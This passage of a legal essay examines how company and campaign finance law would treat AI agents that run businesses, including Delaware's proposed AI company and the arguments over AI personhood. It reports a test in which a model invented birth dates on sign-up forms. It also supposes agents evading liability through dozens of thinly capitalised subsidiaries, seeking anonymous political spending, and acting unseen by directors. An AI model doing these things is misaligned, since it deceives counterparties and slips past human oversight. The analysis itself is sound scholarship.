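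Managers also owe the company fiduciary duties, meaning they must act loyally and carefully on its behalf. In the 1930s Charles Guth, president of the sweet and soda company Loft, used its money and staff to build Pepsi-Cola for himself. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the Delaware Supreme Court made him hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft. Judges are more forgiving about the duty of care. They leave an honest and informed decision alone even if it turns out badly, and most large companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness.

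A board must still try to monitor the company's main risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after its contaminated products killed three people, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who put an AI agent in charge without arranging for reports on what it did could face a similar claim.

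Shareholders elect the directors, usually every year, and vote on mergers. These votes are a check on AI agents as well as on people, since new directors can switch an agent off. Managers could escape that check by using the company's money to buy its shares and then voting them, so under Delaware law, shares that belong to the corporation or to a subsidiary it controls carry no votes.

Disclosure rules protect owners from losing control of a company without noticing. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must generally report it within five business days, and investors who may seek influence must also state why they bought the shares. The UK threshold is 3%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in 2025 that Elon Musk reported his Twitter stake 11 days late and saved at least $150 million because other shareholders sold without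 knowing who was buying.

Limited liability means that a company's owners ordinarily do not have to pay its debts from their own assets. A court can make them pay if they abuse the company, for instance by mixing its money with their own or using it for fraud. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil. Delaware courts seldom do it, and the UK Supreme Court in *Prest v Petrodel* (2013) largely confined it to cases where someone uses a company to escape an existing obligation.

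### Human directors and companies without members

Every director of a Delaware corporation must be human, and a UK company needs at least one human director. If the parts dealer is a corporation, its agent cannot sit on the board. The rule gives courts somebody to sue or disqualify, but does not ensure this person makes the decisions. Delaware requires only one director, and a director who approves whatever the agent proposes satisfies the rule but may breach the duty of care.

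Limited liability companies, or LLCs, have no such rule. Their owners, called members, can write almost any system of management into an operating agreement. Delaware even lets the agreement abolish fiduciary duties, leaving only a duty to carry out the contract in good faith.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, saw that this freedom might put software in control. His method, from *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), works roughly as follows:

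1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the LLC to act as a piece of software determines.
3. The person transfers the software and some money to the LLC.
4. The person withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The software would then control a legal person without being one. The money would belong to the LLC, and the LLC would have no owner who could vote to spend it differently.

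Many LLC statutes pose an obvious obstacle because they dissolve a company after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. He also suggests avoiding it by making two LLCs members of each other. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), disputes Bayern's reading of the statutes and doubts that courts would accept it. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thinks the method works and that states will be slow to prohibit it because they compete for the fees companies pay.

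Scherer probably has the better argument about the LLC with no members, because a legislature that dissolves such companies after 90 days is very unlikely to have wanted them to last forever. The version with two LLCs is harder to dismiss, because each company has a member.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argued that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. They think a ban would fail and prefer to give such companies their own legal form. Neither is a neutral observer, since Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the form.

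The Delaware General Assembly's June draft would permit this new form, the AIC, only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial lasting 30 months.

An AIC has exactly one member. Under the company chapter, the member can be a human or one of several kinds of Delaware entity, such as a corporation or an LLC. Under the sandbox chapter, only an "entity" can apply, the applicant must become the member, and the definition of an entity excludes individuals, so no human could own an AIC directly during the trial. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change that, which blocks Bayern's four steps.

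Section 81-301 makes the AI manager an agent of the AIC. For these companies, that settles the old question of whether software can legally be an agent. If the AIC loses its manager, the member must appoint another AI agent within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

The AIC may pursue any lawful purpose, for profit or not, except banking. Unlike an ordinary Delaware company, it must file a "reasonably detailed" description of its business, and it has only the powers necessary or convenient for that business. A member who allows the AIC to do business outside the description, and knew or should have known about it, loses limited liability. These rules revive the canal company's restriction. The member can amend the description at any time, but the sandbox's administrator can stop anything outside the approved application.

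The AIC must be "adequately capitalized". Among other things, its assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. The member must add money whenever the AIC falls short, and creditors can enforce that obligation. Read literally, this nearly cancels limited liability. If the minimum were $100,000 and a court ordered an AIC with $500,000 in assets to pay $3 million, the member would have to add just over $2.6 million. Yet § 81-303 protects the member from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which clause prevails. A creditor might gain little from winning if the member were an LLC with little money, although applicants must prove adequate capital when they apply.

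The manager must document every action in a signed record. The member can read these records and the administrator can demand them, but the draft does not require anyone to read them, and it does not require the agent to give reasons. Failing to observe formalities does not by itself make the member liable.

The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can dissolve an AIC if a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General asks. The grounds include too little capital, unlawful activity, business outside the stated purpose and 30 days without an agent. The sandbox's administrator can act faster and needs only reasonable grounds to believe that a participant is breaking the rules or acting against public policy. Every applicant must swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its agent.

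Each test may last up to 24 months. Participants can seek exemptions from state rules, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, so on a literal reading it could not sell to individual people. The parts dealer could supply a garage that was a company, but not a mechanic trading under her own name. Andon Market would have to turn away nearly all its customers to become an AIC.

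The public could see an AIC's certificate of formation, which names its member and describes its business. Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover applications, reports or any of the agent's records that reach the regulator. The state committee that admits participants would not be subject to judicial review. The committee's final report, due within six months after the last test ends, might be the public's first detailed account of what the agents did.

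### What the manager owes

Under § 81-405, the member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. No such clause covers the manager, which only has to comply with the operating agreement and the statute. This reverses ordinary company law, where the duties fall mainly on whoever runs the business.

A court could fill the gap, because agents owe loyalty to their principals under the general law, the draft makes the manager an agent, and § 81-105 preserves general legal principles. Enforcing the duty would be harder, because the software has no money to pay damages and only the member can sue in the AIC's name. That restriction also undermines the member's own duty, since the AIC could sue the member for a breach only if the member brought the case.

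A sole owner usually wants its company to do well, so this may not matter until the AIC runs out of money. Creditors of an insolvent Delaware corporation can sue its directors on the corporation's behalf. An AIC's creditors could ask for its dissolution or demand missing capital from the member, but § 81-702 appears to prevent them from suing over a manager that gambled away the assets.

An AI agent may favour its developer's partners or pursue a goal left over from training, even though it has no family business to enrich. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, which is a useful first step. Requiring the member to test the agent for such preferences would protect creditors better than placing a duty on the software.

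### An ordinary company in between

The draft forbids an AIC to be the member of another AIC, presumably to prevent chains of companies in which one AI agent owns the next. A chain can still form with one extra link:

1. AIC One forms an ordinary Delaware LLC and owns all of it.
2. The LLC applies to the sandbox and becomes the member of AIC Two.

The LLC is an eligible member, and the draft has no rule about who owns the member. AIC One can also manage the LLC, because an LLC's manager need not be human. AIC One's agent would then choose AIC Two's manager and collect AIC Two's profits. A corporation used in place of the LLC would need at least one human director.

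Ownership can also form a loop. Suppose a woman owns an LLC that is the member of an AIC, and she gives the LLC to the AIC. Each company now owns the other and no human owns either, much as in Bayern's version with two LLCs. The restrictions on transferring an AIC do not apply, because its member has not changed.

The rule as written therefore fails, though the committee could refuse the second application and the administrator could dissolve a loop as contrary to public policy. Both safeguards would disappear if AICs left the sandbox, so the drafters should extend the ban to indirect ownership and require that a human ultimately control every member.

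### No limits on acquisitions or politics

Apart from the rule about members, the draft sets no limit on the companies an AIC may buy or create, and it has no clause on political spending. An AIC need not seek a profit, so its stated purpose could be political campaigning. The committee can attach conditions when it admits an applicant, but it is not required to address these subjects.

This seems to be deliberate. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware, "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company." When a reporter asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but he did not think a company would really do it.

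### The argument over traceability

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that legal form makes an AI agent's conduct visible and traceable and gives injured people somebody to sue. They warn that without it, the activity will move offshore or to anonymous networks that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, also thinks no party is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong.

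Registration would help a supplier find out whom it was dealing with, though people who want to hide what their agents do would presumably not apply. The AIC's capital and records also add to ordinary company law. But an LLC already gives a claimant a named defendant, and regulators already hold deployers responsible for their agents. The draft would weaken that responsibility, because under § 81-303 a claimant cannot make the member pay on agency principles alone if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. An injured person might prefer a rich deployer who is hard to find to a visible company with little money.

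The House Oversight Committee is investigating the draft for "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency", according to a committee press release carried by Targeted News Service. On 26 October 2026 its Republican chairman, James Comer, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. The governor's office was reviewing the letter. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting states' AI initiatives. It also reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield looked too generous and lacked a well-developed justification.

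Quinn reported that the bill had still not been introduced on 19 November, and its backers expect it to be introduced in 2027. It needs a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax. Delaware also has a financial motive, since taxes and fees on companies supply about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit" to Delaware. LoPucki's prediction that states would compete for fees looks sound so far.

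### Whether AI should be a legal person

An AIC would be a juristic person, as a company is, with software as its manager. Juristic persons have whatever rights lawmakers find convenient to give them, and a court can dissolve them, whereas natural persons have basic rights that do not depend on being useful to anyone. Opponents of the AIC often describe it as a step towards legal personhood for AI. The draft does call the manager a "person", but only for the purposes of its own rules, and it gives the software no property.

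Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose both kinds of personhood for frontier AI systems. They argue that human-like rights require the right sort of consciousness. They consider today's neural networks unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, and argue that even a conscious system would not qualify because frontier AI operates more like a swarm than an individual. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, expects a substantial push for personhood soon from individuals, companies and AIs themselves.

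The argument about consciousness does not apply to an AIC, because companies have never needed to be conscious. Hoel and Aguirre's separate case against machine corporations is more relevant, as are their recommendations, which include registration, readable decisions and control by natural persons. The Delaware draft provides for registration and at least requires records, but it does not ensure that a human is in control.

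Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) had already argued in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that the best analogy for robot rights is corporate rights, which they think have mainly increased capital's influence over politics and law. They fear that robot rights would protect companies from accountability. The AIC's liability shield gives that fear some support, although the shield protects the member rather than the machine.

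Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the strongest opposing case, which is that AIs should have rights for the sake of human safety. They argue that under current law, humans and highly capable AIs with different goals face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering it, even though both would be better off at peace. If AIs had basic private-law rights, such as the right to own property and enforce contracts, either side would lose future trade by attacking. The argument depends on courts being strong enough to enforce those contracts against both sides. It also supports a different arrangement from an AIC, where the AI cannot accumulate property for itself because everything belongs to a company with another owner.

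Some critics worry that giving AI systems rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even if an AI were a natural person, US law would allow a mandatory off-switch that suspended the system and stored its weights and state, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 denied legal personhood to AI, in laws that also cover animals and inanimate objects. These laws might not stop an AIC, because it would be a company and American states generally recognise one another's companies. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would target such companies more directly by barring AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. Voters seem to side with the opponents. In a June 2026 poll cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Should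 AIs be people too*, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. The institute is not neutral, since Aguirre is its president, and the question was not about companies that humans own and AI agents manage.

### Splitting a business into 40 companies

Whoever is right about personhood, AI agents make it very cheap to create and run companies. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses the consequences in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Owners can split a business among many companies, each with little capital, so that an injured person can claim against only one.

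Suppose a business with $2 million of capital could cause $10 million of harm, for instance by selling a batch of faulty brakes, and a safety check would cut the probability of the accident from 5% to 1%. The check would reduce the expected loss by $400,000 (4% of $10 million), so it is worth buying at any price below that. But the owner loses only the capital of the company that sold the brakes. The table shows how much the victims could recover and how much a self-interested owner would pay for the check.

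| Companies | Capital of each | Share of the harm paid | Most the owner would pay for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000,000 | 20% | $80,000 |
| 5 | $400,000 | 4% | $16,000 |
| 40 | $50,000 | 0.5% | $2,000 |

A check that cost $50,000 would be worthwhile for the single company but not for any of the 40. Forcing the owner to merge them into five larger companies would barely help.

Owners split businesses into separate companies to limit liability long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued Carlton, who owned ten corporations, most with two cabs each and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable on the facts alleged, though it accepted that a claimant might be able to treat the ten corporations as a single business. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the English Court of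 Appeal likewise allowed a group of companies to structure itself so that future liabilities would fall on a particular subsidiary. Carlton had to do the paperwork for each corporation, but an AI agent could do it for thousands.

Zucca also points out that many of these companies will run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail together. If the $10 million of harm came from all 40 companies at once, at $250,000 each, the victims could collect the full $2 million but would still be $8 million short. An insurer that normally relies on only a few policyholders failing at a time would have to pay for all of them. The model's developer is best placed to prevent the defect but currently bears only a small fraction of such losses. Zucca compares the developer to a bank that sells its loans. Regulators commonly make such a bank keep at least 5% of the risk, which here would be $400,000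 of the $8 million. He argues that the developer should bear nearly all of it, and the full $10 million if nobody can observe how careful the developer was.

Higher capital requirements may not solve this. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but one year in 200. If a shared defect is likely to cause a disaster only once in 500 years, companies could meet that standard without holding any capital for the disaster, and they would gain almost nothing by preventing it.

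Zucca would combine the liability of all companies under common control and make developers pay for harm from defects in their models. The first change deals well with splitting if control includes control through an AI agent. The second is more contestable because it can be hard to tell whether harm came from a defective model or from a deployer using a good one badly.

The sandbox would limit splitting, because each AIC would need the committee's approval. But Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that she wants to be able to move the AIC from the sandbox into permanent law if the test succeeds. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so an owner who split one company into 40 would pay the state $40,000 a year instead of $1,000.

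### The parts dealer's subsidiaries and shares

Under company law, the dealer may buy shares in its rival if it discloses them. Splitting the purchase among its 40 subsidiaries would not avoid the 5% rule, which counts all shares whose votes the dealer directly or indirectly controls. If each subsidiary bought 0.2%, the dealer would pass the threshold with the twenty-sixth purchase and have five business days to report. The duty to report applies even if no human at the company knew about the purchases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can win a civil case without proving intent.

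If the dealer wants influence over the rival, it must also state why it bought the shares. A human will have to ask the agent for the reason, and its explanation may be unreliable. Once the dealer has reported, the rival's other shareholders know who is buying and still hold 92% of the votes. Gaining influence this way is acceptable unless the antitrust authorities object.

The dealer's own directors bear more responsibility. They may let an agent buy shares and form companies within limits they have set, but if they learned of 40 new subsidiaries from the newspaper, they have probably failed in their duty of oversight. Shareholders could vote them out but might recover little money from them.

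The subsidiaries are almost certainly lawful. If they are corporations they need human directors, but one person could serve on all 40 boards, and LLCs need none. American companies have not had to report their ultimate owners to the federal government since March 2025, whereas the UK keeps a public register of people who control more than a quarter of a company. Whether the subsidiaries are legitimate depends on what they are for. There may be ordinary business reasons to put each warehouse in a separate company with its own insurance. If the agent put $50,000 into each one so that nobody could collect more after an accident, the dealer would keep the profits and leave strangers with most of the risk. A court might treat the 40 as one business or pierce the veil, but *Walkovszky* suggests that claimants should not rely on either.

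If the dealer were an AIC, the rules would be stricter in one respect. A stated purpose of selling vehicle parts probably would not cover buying a stake in a listed rival, and a member who knowingly allowed the purchase could lose limited liability. But the member could avoid this by amending the statement of purpose and getting the committee's approval before the agent bought any shares.

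## Political spending: influence and corruption

Company law would let the parts dealer's agent spend $5 million on an election, just as it would let the agent spend that money on shelving. The limits come from campaign finance law, and in the United States they are narrow. Congress may stop donors from buying officials' decisions, but it generally may not limit how much Americans spend to persuade voters, because the Supreme Court treats such spending as speech protected by the First Amendment.

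### Contributions and independent spending

After the Watergate scandal, Congress limited both donations to candidates and independent spending in support of them. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on donations and struck down the limits on spending. The Court reasoned that a cap on donations restricts a donor's own speech only slightly, because a donation shows support but the candidate decides what to say with the money. A large donation may also be payment for a favour. A cap on what someone spends on her own advertisements directly reduces how much she can say. The Court also thought such spending was less likely to serve as a bribe, because the candidate has not arranged it and may even find it unhelpful.

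The government had defended the limits partly as a way to even out the influence of rich and poor. The Court called that aim "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". On this reasoning, Congress could not restrict an AI agent's campaigning merely because it drowned out everyone else's.

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended to corporations and unions the right to make independent expenditures, meaning election spending not coordinated with a candidate. Citizens United, a conservative non-profit corporation, wanted to offer cable television viewers a film attacking Hillary Clinton shortly before the 2008 primaries, but federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts out of their own funds. The Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. A federal appeals court soon applied the same reasoning to allow groups that make only independent expenditures, known as super PACs,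 to accept contributions of any size.

Shaun McCutcheon, an Alabama businessman, wanted to donate to more candidates than the law allowed. Each gift was within the limit for a single candidate, but Congress had also capped a donor's total at $123,200 over two years. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down that cap. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may target only quid pro quo corruption (the exchange of money for an official act) or its appearance. A donor who gets a senator's gratitude and a quick reply to his calls has not corrupted anyone in this sense.

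The latest decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (*NRSC v. FEC*), issued on 30 June 2026. It struck down federal limits on what a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates, overruling a 2001 decision that had upheld such limits partly to curb donors' undue influence. The Court noted that the 2026 limit for a national party committee was at most $130,600 for a House candidate and about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the majority thought other rules already stopped donors from using a party to get around the limits on gifts to candidates. A gift to the party that the donor earmarks for a candidate counts as a gift to that candidate, and parties and candidates must disclose what they receive.

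The three dissenters warned of "untold harm" to the political system, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026). The sums involved support some of their concern. A donor can give a House candidate only $3,500 per election directly, but can give a national party committee $44,300 a year. If a hundred donors each give the committee that maximum, the party can now plan with a single House candidate how to spend all $4.43 million.

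The decision did not change the limits on gifts from individuals or from corporate PACs, which are committees that companies run with voluntary donations from managers and shareholders. Corporations can still fund outside groups, according to the law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). The table shows the main federal rules that now apply to different spenders.

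| Spender | Gift to a federal candidate | Gift to a super PAC | Independent advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Up to $3,500 per election | No limit | No limit |
| US corporation | Forbidden | No limit | No limit |
| Company with a federal contract | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unsettled |
| Foreign national | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### Rules about who is spending

The federal statute defines a "person" to include individuals, partnerships, committees, associations, corporations, unions and "any other organization or group of persons". An AI agent is none of these. Under the statute, only a person can make a contribution or expenditure, so it would not cover money that an agent spent entirely on its own account. This gap matters little now, because software cannot own money and whatever an agent spends belongs to a person or group that the statute covers.

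Campaign finance law is weaker on LLCs. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) treats an LLC's contribution as coming from a corporation or from the LLC's owners, depending on the LLC's tax status. If the LLC without members that Bayern describes were possible, the FEC might have no owners to attribute its contribution to.

If a personal agent donates $50 to a candidate from its user's bank account, the gift counts towards the user's contribution limit. Campaigns' online forms usually ask donors to confirm that they are citizens or permanent residents, that they have no federal contract and that the money is their own. An agent that ticks these boxes makes the statements for its user. In Andon Labs' test with real businesses, one leading model invented birth dates to get through sign-up forms, so campaigns should not put much trust in these confirmations.

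Foreign nationals may not contribute or make independent expenditures in any American election, federal, state or local. Permanent residents are exempt. Under the FEC's rules, a foreign national also may not take part in a company's decisions about election spending. An American subsidiary of a foreign company may spend its own American earnings on elections, provided that only citizens and permanent residents make the decisions.

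An AI agent has no nationality, but the people who build and use it do. If a Canadian engineer at the parts dealer sets the agent's political budget, she has probably taken part in a decision that the law closes to foreigners. A Chinese developer whose model the dealer downloaded probably has not, because the developer knows nothing about the election. That would change if the developer had trained the model to favour certain candidates. A foreign-owned dealer also has to show that Americans made the decision, which it cannot do if nobody made it.

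Companies with federal contracts may not contribute to candidates, parties or super PACs. In 2017 Suffolk Construction, a Boston builder, agreed to pay a $34,000 penalty for giving $200,000 to a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton. The same ban would apply to the parts dealer if it had a contract to supply brake pads for Postal Service vans. An agent can easily miss the ban because the contract and the donation may be otherwise unrelated.

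Nobody may contribute in another person's name. Suppose the agent gives a super PAC $125,000 from each of the dealer's 40 subsidiaries. The super PAC would report 40 unfamiliar donors instead of one donor of $5 million. If the dealer sent the subsidiaries money for this purpose, it has probably broken the rule, but this can be hard to prove. In 2011 a company called W Spann LLC gave $1 million to a super PAC supporting Mitt Romney and dissolved about four months after it was formed. A former colleague of Romney's later said the money was his. The FEC's commissioners split evenly in 2016 over whether to pursue the case, so the agency did not pursue it.

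A criminal conviction under these rules requires a knowing and wilful violation, which raises the problem of attributing intent. The FEC can seek civil penalties without proving this state of mind.

### Disclosure and lobbying

*Citizens United* struck down limits on corporate independent spending, but eight of the nine justices upheld the rules that make spenders identify themselves, because voters can use the information to judge a message and shareholders can use it to object to their company's spending. Anyone who makes independent expenditures of more than $250 in a year must report them to the FEC. Expenditures of $10,000 or more must be reported within 48 hours. In the last weeks before an election, those of $1,000 or more must be reported within 24 hours. The advertisement must also name whoever paid for it.

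A super PAC must disclose its donors, but a donor may be a non-profit organisation that generally does not have to disclose its own donors. Journalists call such spending dark money. An AI agent looking for a way to spend anonymously on politics would find this one quickly, because it is legal and lawyers have described it in detail.

If the parts dealer buys the advertisements itself, the reports will show its name, the amount and the candidate, but not that software chose the candidate. An employee must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that the dealer did not coordinate the spending with a campaign, even if only the agent dealt with the advertising firms and the employee never saw those conversations.

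Lobbying rules have a larger gap. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is an "individual" whom a client pays to contact federal officials more than once and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. A company with staff lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Software is not an individual, so if the dealer's agent writes to every member of Congress each week and no employee qualifies as a lobbyist, the dealer apparently does not have to register. An agent could also take over enough of a human lobbyist's work to bring her below the 20% threshold. Britain's register would not close the gap, because it covers only consultants who lobby ministers and senior officials for others, not companies that lobby for themselves.

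Officials do read such letters. Kreps and Kriner, in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. The legislators' response rates to the two sets differed by less than two percentage points, and current models write far better than GPT-3 did.

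Writing to officials is lawful, and antitrust law generally permits it even when the writer wants to hurt a competitor. An agent that writes as the parts dealer is doing openly what companies have long done. Inventing constituents is different. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fake. Firms paid by broadband companies produced many of these, and one college student submitted more than 7 million using simple software.

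### Is an agent's spending protected speech?

Someone who wanted to stop AI agents from spending on elections would meet an argument that draws on the Supreme Court's own cases:

1. The First Amendment protects speech whoever the speaker is. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court held that the value of speech to the public does not depend on whether it comes from a corporation or an individual.
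2. Voters benefit from hearing more information and more arguments, including those that software produces.
3. Independent spending does not corrupt officials, and preventing corruption is the only reason the Court accepts for limiting what Americans spend on campaigns.
4. The government therefore may not limit an AI agent's independent spending.

Parts of this argument have academic support. In *Siri-ously? Free Speech Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Massaro and Norton concluded that American free speech law gives so much weight to listeners' interests, and so little to the nature of the speaker, that it might extend to AI. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson reach the more limited conclusion that the First Amendment protects much of what AI programs produce, but for the sake of the people who make and use the programs.

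*Bellotti*'s premise about speakers is less secure than the opinion suggests. Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Citizens United*, objected that corporations cannot vote or run for office and have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires". The majority answered that a corporation is an association of citizens, who do not lose their rights by acting together. That answer is somewhat strained for a large company whose shareholders mostly own it through pension funds. It does not apply to an agent with no people behind it, such as one managing two companies that are each other's only owners. The majority's reasoning therefore gives a court a good reason to treat ownerless software differently from corporations.

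*Bluman v. FEC* (2011) shows that the legality of political spending can depend on who the spender is. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York, wanted to donate to candidates and hand out flyers in Central Park supporting President Obama's re-election. A three-judge federal court upheld the ban on foreign spending, and the Supreme Court affirmed the result without writing an opinion. The judges held that the government may exclude people outside the American political community from taking part in self-government. They answered the objection that corporations and children cannot vote either by saying that both belong to that community. Brett Kavanaugh wrote the opinion. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court opens floodgates to more coordinated campaign spending* reports that, as a justice, he also wrote the majority opinion in *NRSC v. FEC*.

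If Congress can stop a Canadian with political beliefs from printing flyers, as *Bluman* held, it can probably stop software that no American owns from doing the same. But *Bluman* concerned foreign influence, so it would give Congress little support for restricting an agent that an American company owns and instructs.

*Bluman* also weakens the premise about listeners, because the court upheld the ban even though New Yorkers might have found the flyers useful. The strongest precedent for listeners is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without first asking the Post Office for it. The two cases are compatible if people have a right to read what an unprotected speaker has written, but not a right to have that speaker pay for election advertisements. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the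 chatbot company Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

The claim that independent spending does not corrupt depends on spenders and candidates being unable to plan together. The FEC's definition of a coordinated expenditure, which the U.S. Supreme Court quotes, covers spending planned with a candidate or made at the candidate's request or suggestion. AI agents could make such contact unnecessary. Campaigns already use public websites to tell friendly super PACs which voters to reach and what to say. An agent could work out much of this guidance from a candidate's speeches and schedule. If the campaign used the same model, its agent might arrive at the same plan.

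Election law therefore has the same difficulty as price-fixing law, where rivals can achieve the effect of an agreement without making one. Spending that fits a candidate's needs perfectly helps her more than the clumsy spending the Court had in mind in *Buckley*, and she will know who paid for it. Under *McCutcheon*, her gratitude is not corruption. But an agent that wrote to her offering $5 million of advertisements in return for a vote would be proposing a bribe, even if it later bought them independently.

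### Speech that somebody chose

The agent's own rights will usually not matter, because a human will be speaking through it. Suppose the parts dealer's chief executive opposes a tariff on imported parts. If she tells the agent to buy advertisements against a senator who supports the tariff, the advertisements are the dealer's speech, just as if she had hired an advertising firm. If she tells the agent to help candidates who oppose the tariff and leaves the rest to it, including which candidates to help, the advertisements are still the dealer's speech, because she chose the opinion they express.

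If she told it only to maximise profit, and it calculated that defeating the senator would be worth more than $5 million to the company, nobody held the opinion the advertisements express. Justice Barrett raised a similar problem in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media companies' right to decide what appears on their sites. She suggested that the Constitution might protect a company's choices less if the company left them to an AI tool, because the link to a human's expression would be weaker.

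A court would probably still protect the dealer, because it is an American corporation and judges do not usually examine how a corporation arrived at its opinions. Once the directors learn of the advertisements and let them run, humans have chosen them anyway. But this also means that a rule requiring a director to approve election spending in advance would stop very little that anyone at the company wanted to say.

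### Countries that cap election spending

Other democracies limit independent spending, usually for the reason that *Buckley* rejected. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the Canadian Supreme Court upheld a cap of C$150,000 on outside groups' national advertising during a campaign because it kept the rich from dominating the debate. The European Court of Human Rights also accepts caps, unless they are too low. In *Bowman v United Kingdom* (1998), it ruled against a British law that in effect let individuals spend no more than £5 on publications promoting or opposing a parliamentary candidate.

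The UK now limits spending by parties, candidates and outside campaigners. A party that contests every seat can spend up to about £35 million in the year before a general election. A 2014 law capped a registered outside campaigner's spending at £450,000 across the country, and ministers have since raised the cap for inflation. The dealer's $5 million would still far exceed it. Splitting the money among 40 subsidiaries would not help, because the total spent under a common plan counts against each campaigner's limit.

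British company law adds a condition that suits AI agents well. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company needs its shareholders' approval before it spends more than £5,000 a year on politics, and directors who ignore the rule may have to repay the money themselves. The shareholders can approve a general budget without choosing the candidates. But an AI agent could not lawfully spend above the £5,000 threshold unless the shareholders had first decided that the company should take part in politics.

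Spending caps also restrict people who have something useful to say and no party to say it for them. But they are easier to apply to AI agents, because a regulator only has to count the money and does not have to find out who chose the message or whether the agent guessed what a candidate wanted.

### Withholding the power to spend

Some American states are trying to get around *Citizens United* by changing the powers they give corporations. A state creates corporations and decides what powers they have. In theory, if it never gives them the power to spend on politics, it has not restricted their speech, because they have no such power to exercise. The effort began in Montana with Jeff Mangan, a former state campaign finance regulator who leads the Transparent Election Initiative. A white paper by Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, partly inspired him, according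 to *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (Mabie, 2026). The original draft of the Montana proposal revoked every power the state had granted corporations, then gave back only those needed for business, according to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025).

That draft would have amended the state constitution. The Montana Supreme Court unanimously rejected it for breaking a rule on how much a single amendment may change, according to KPAX's *Montana Supreme Court rejects initiative on corporate political spending*. The organisers then proposed an ordinary law, Initiative 194. Business groups sued to stop it, but the court dismissed their challenge because it disfavours reviewing initiatives before a vote, News From The States reported.

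The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* contains the initiative's full text. I-194 bars "artificial persons", which include corporations, LLCs and partnerships, from spending money or anything of value to support or oppose candidates, parties, political committees or ballot measures. It also covers companies from other states, because paying for political activity in Montana counts as doing business there. It exempts political committees, genuine news reporting and humans acting for themselves.

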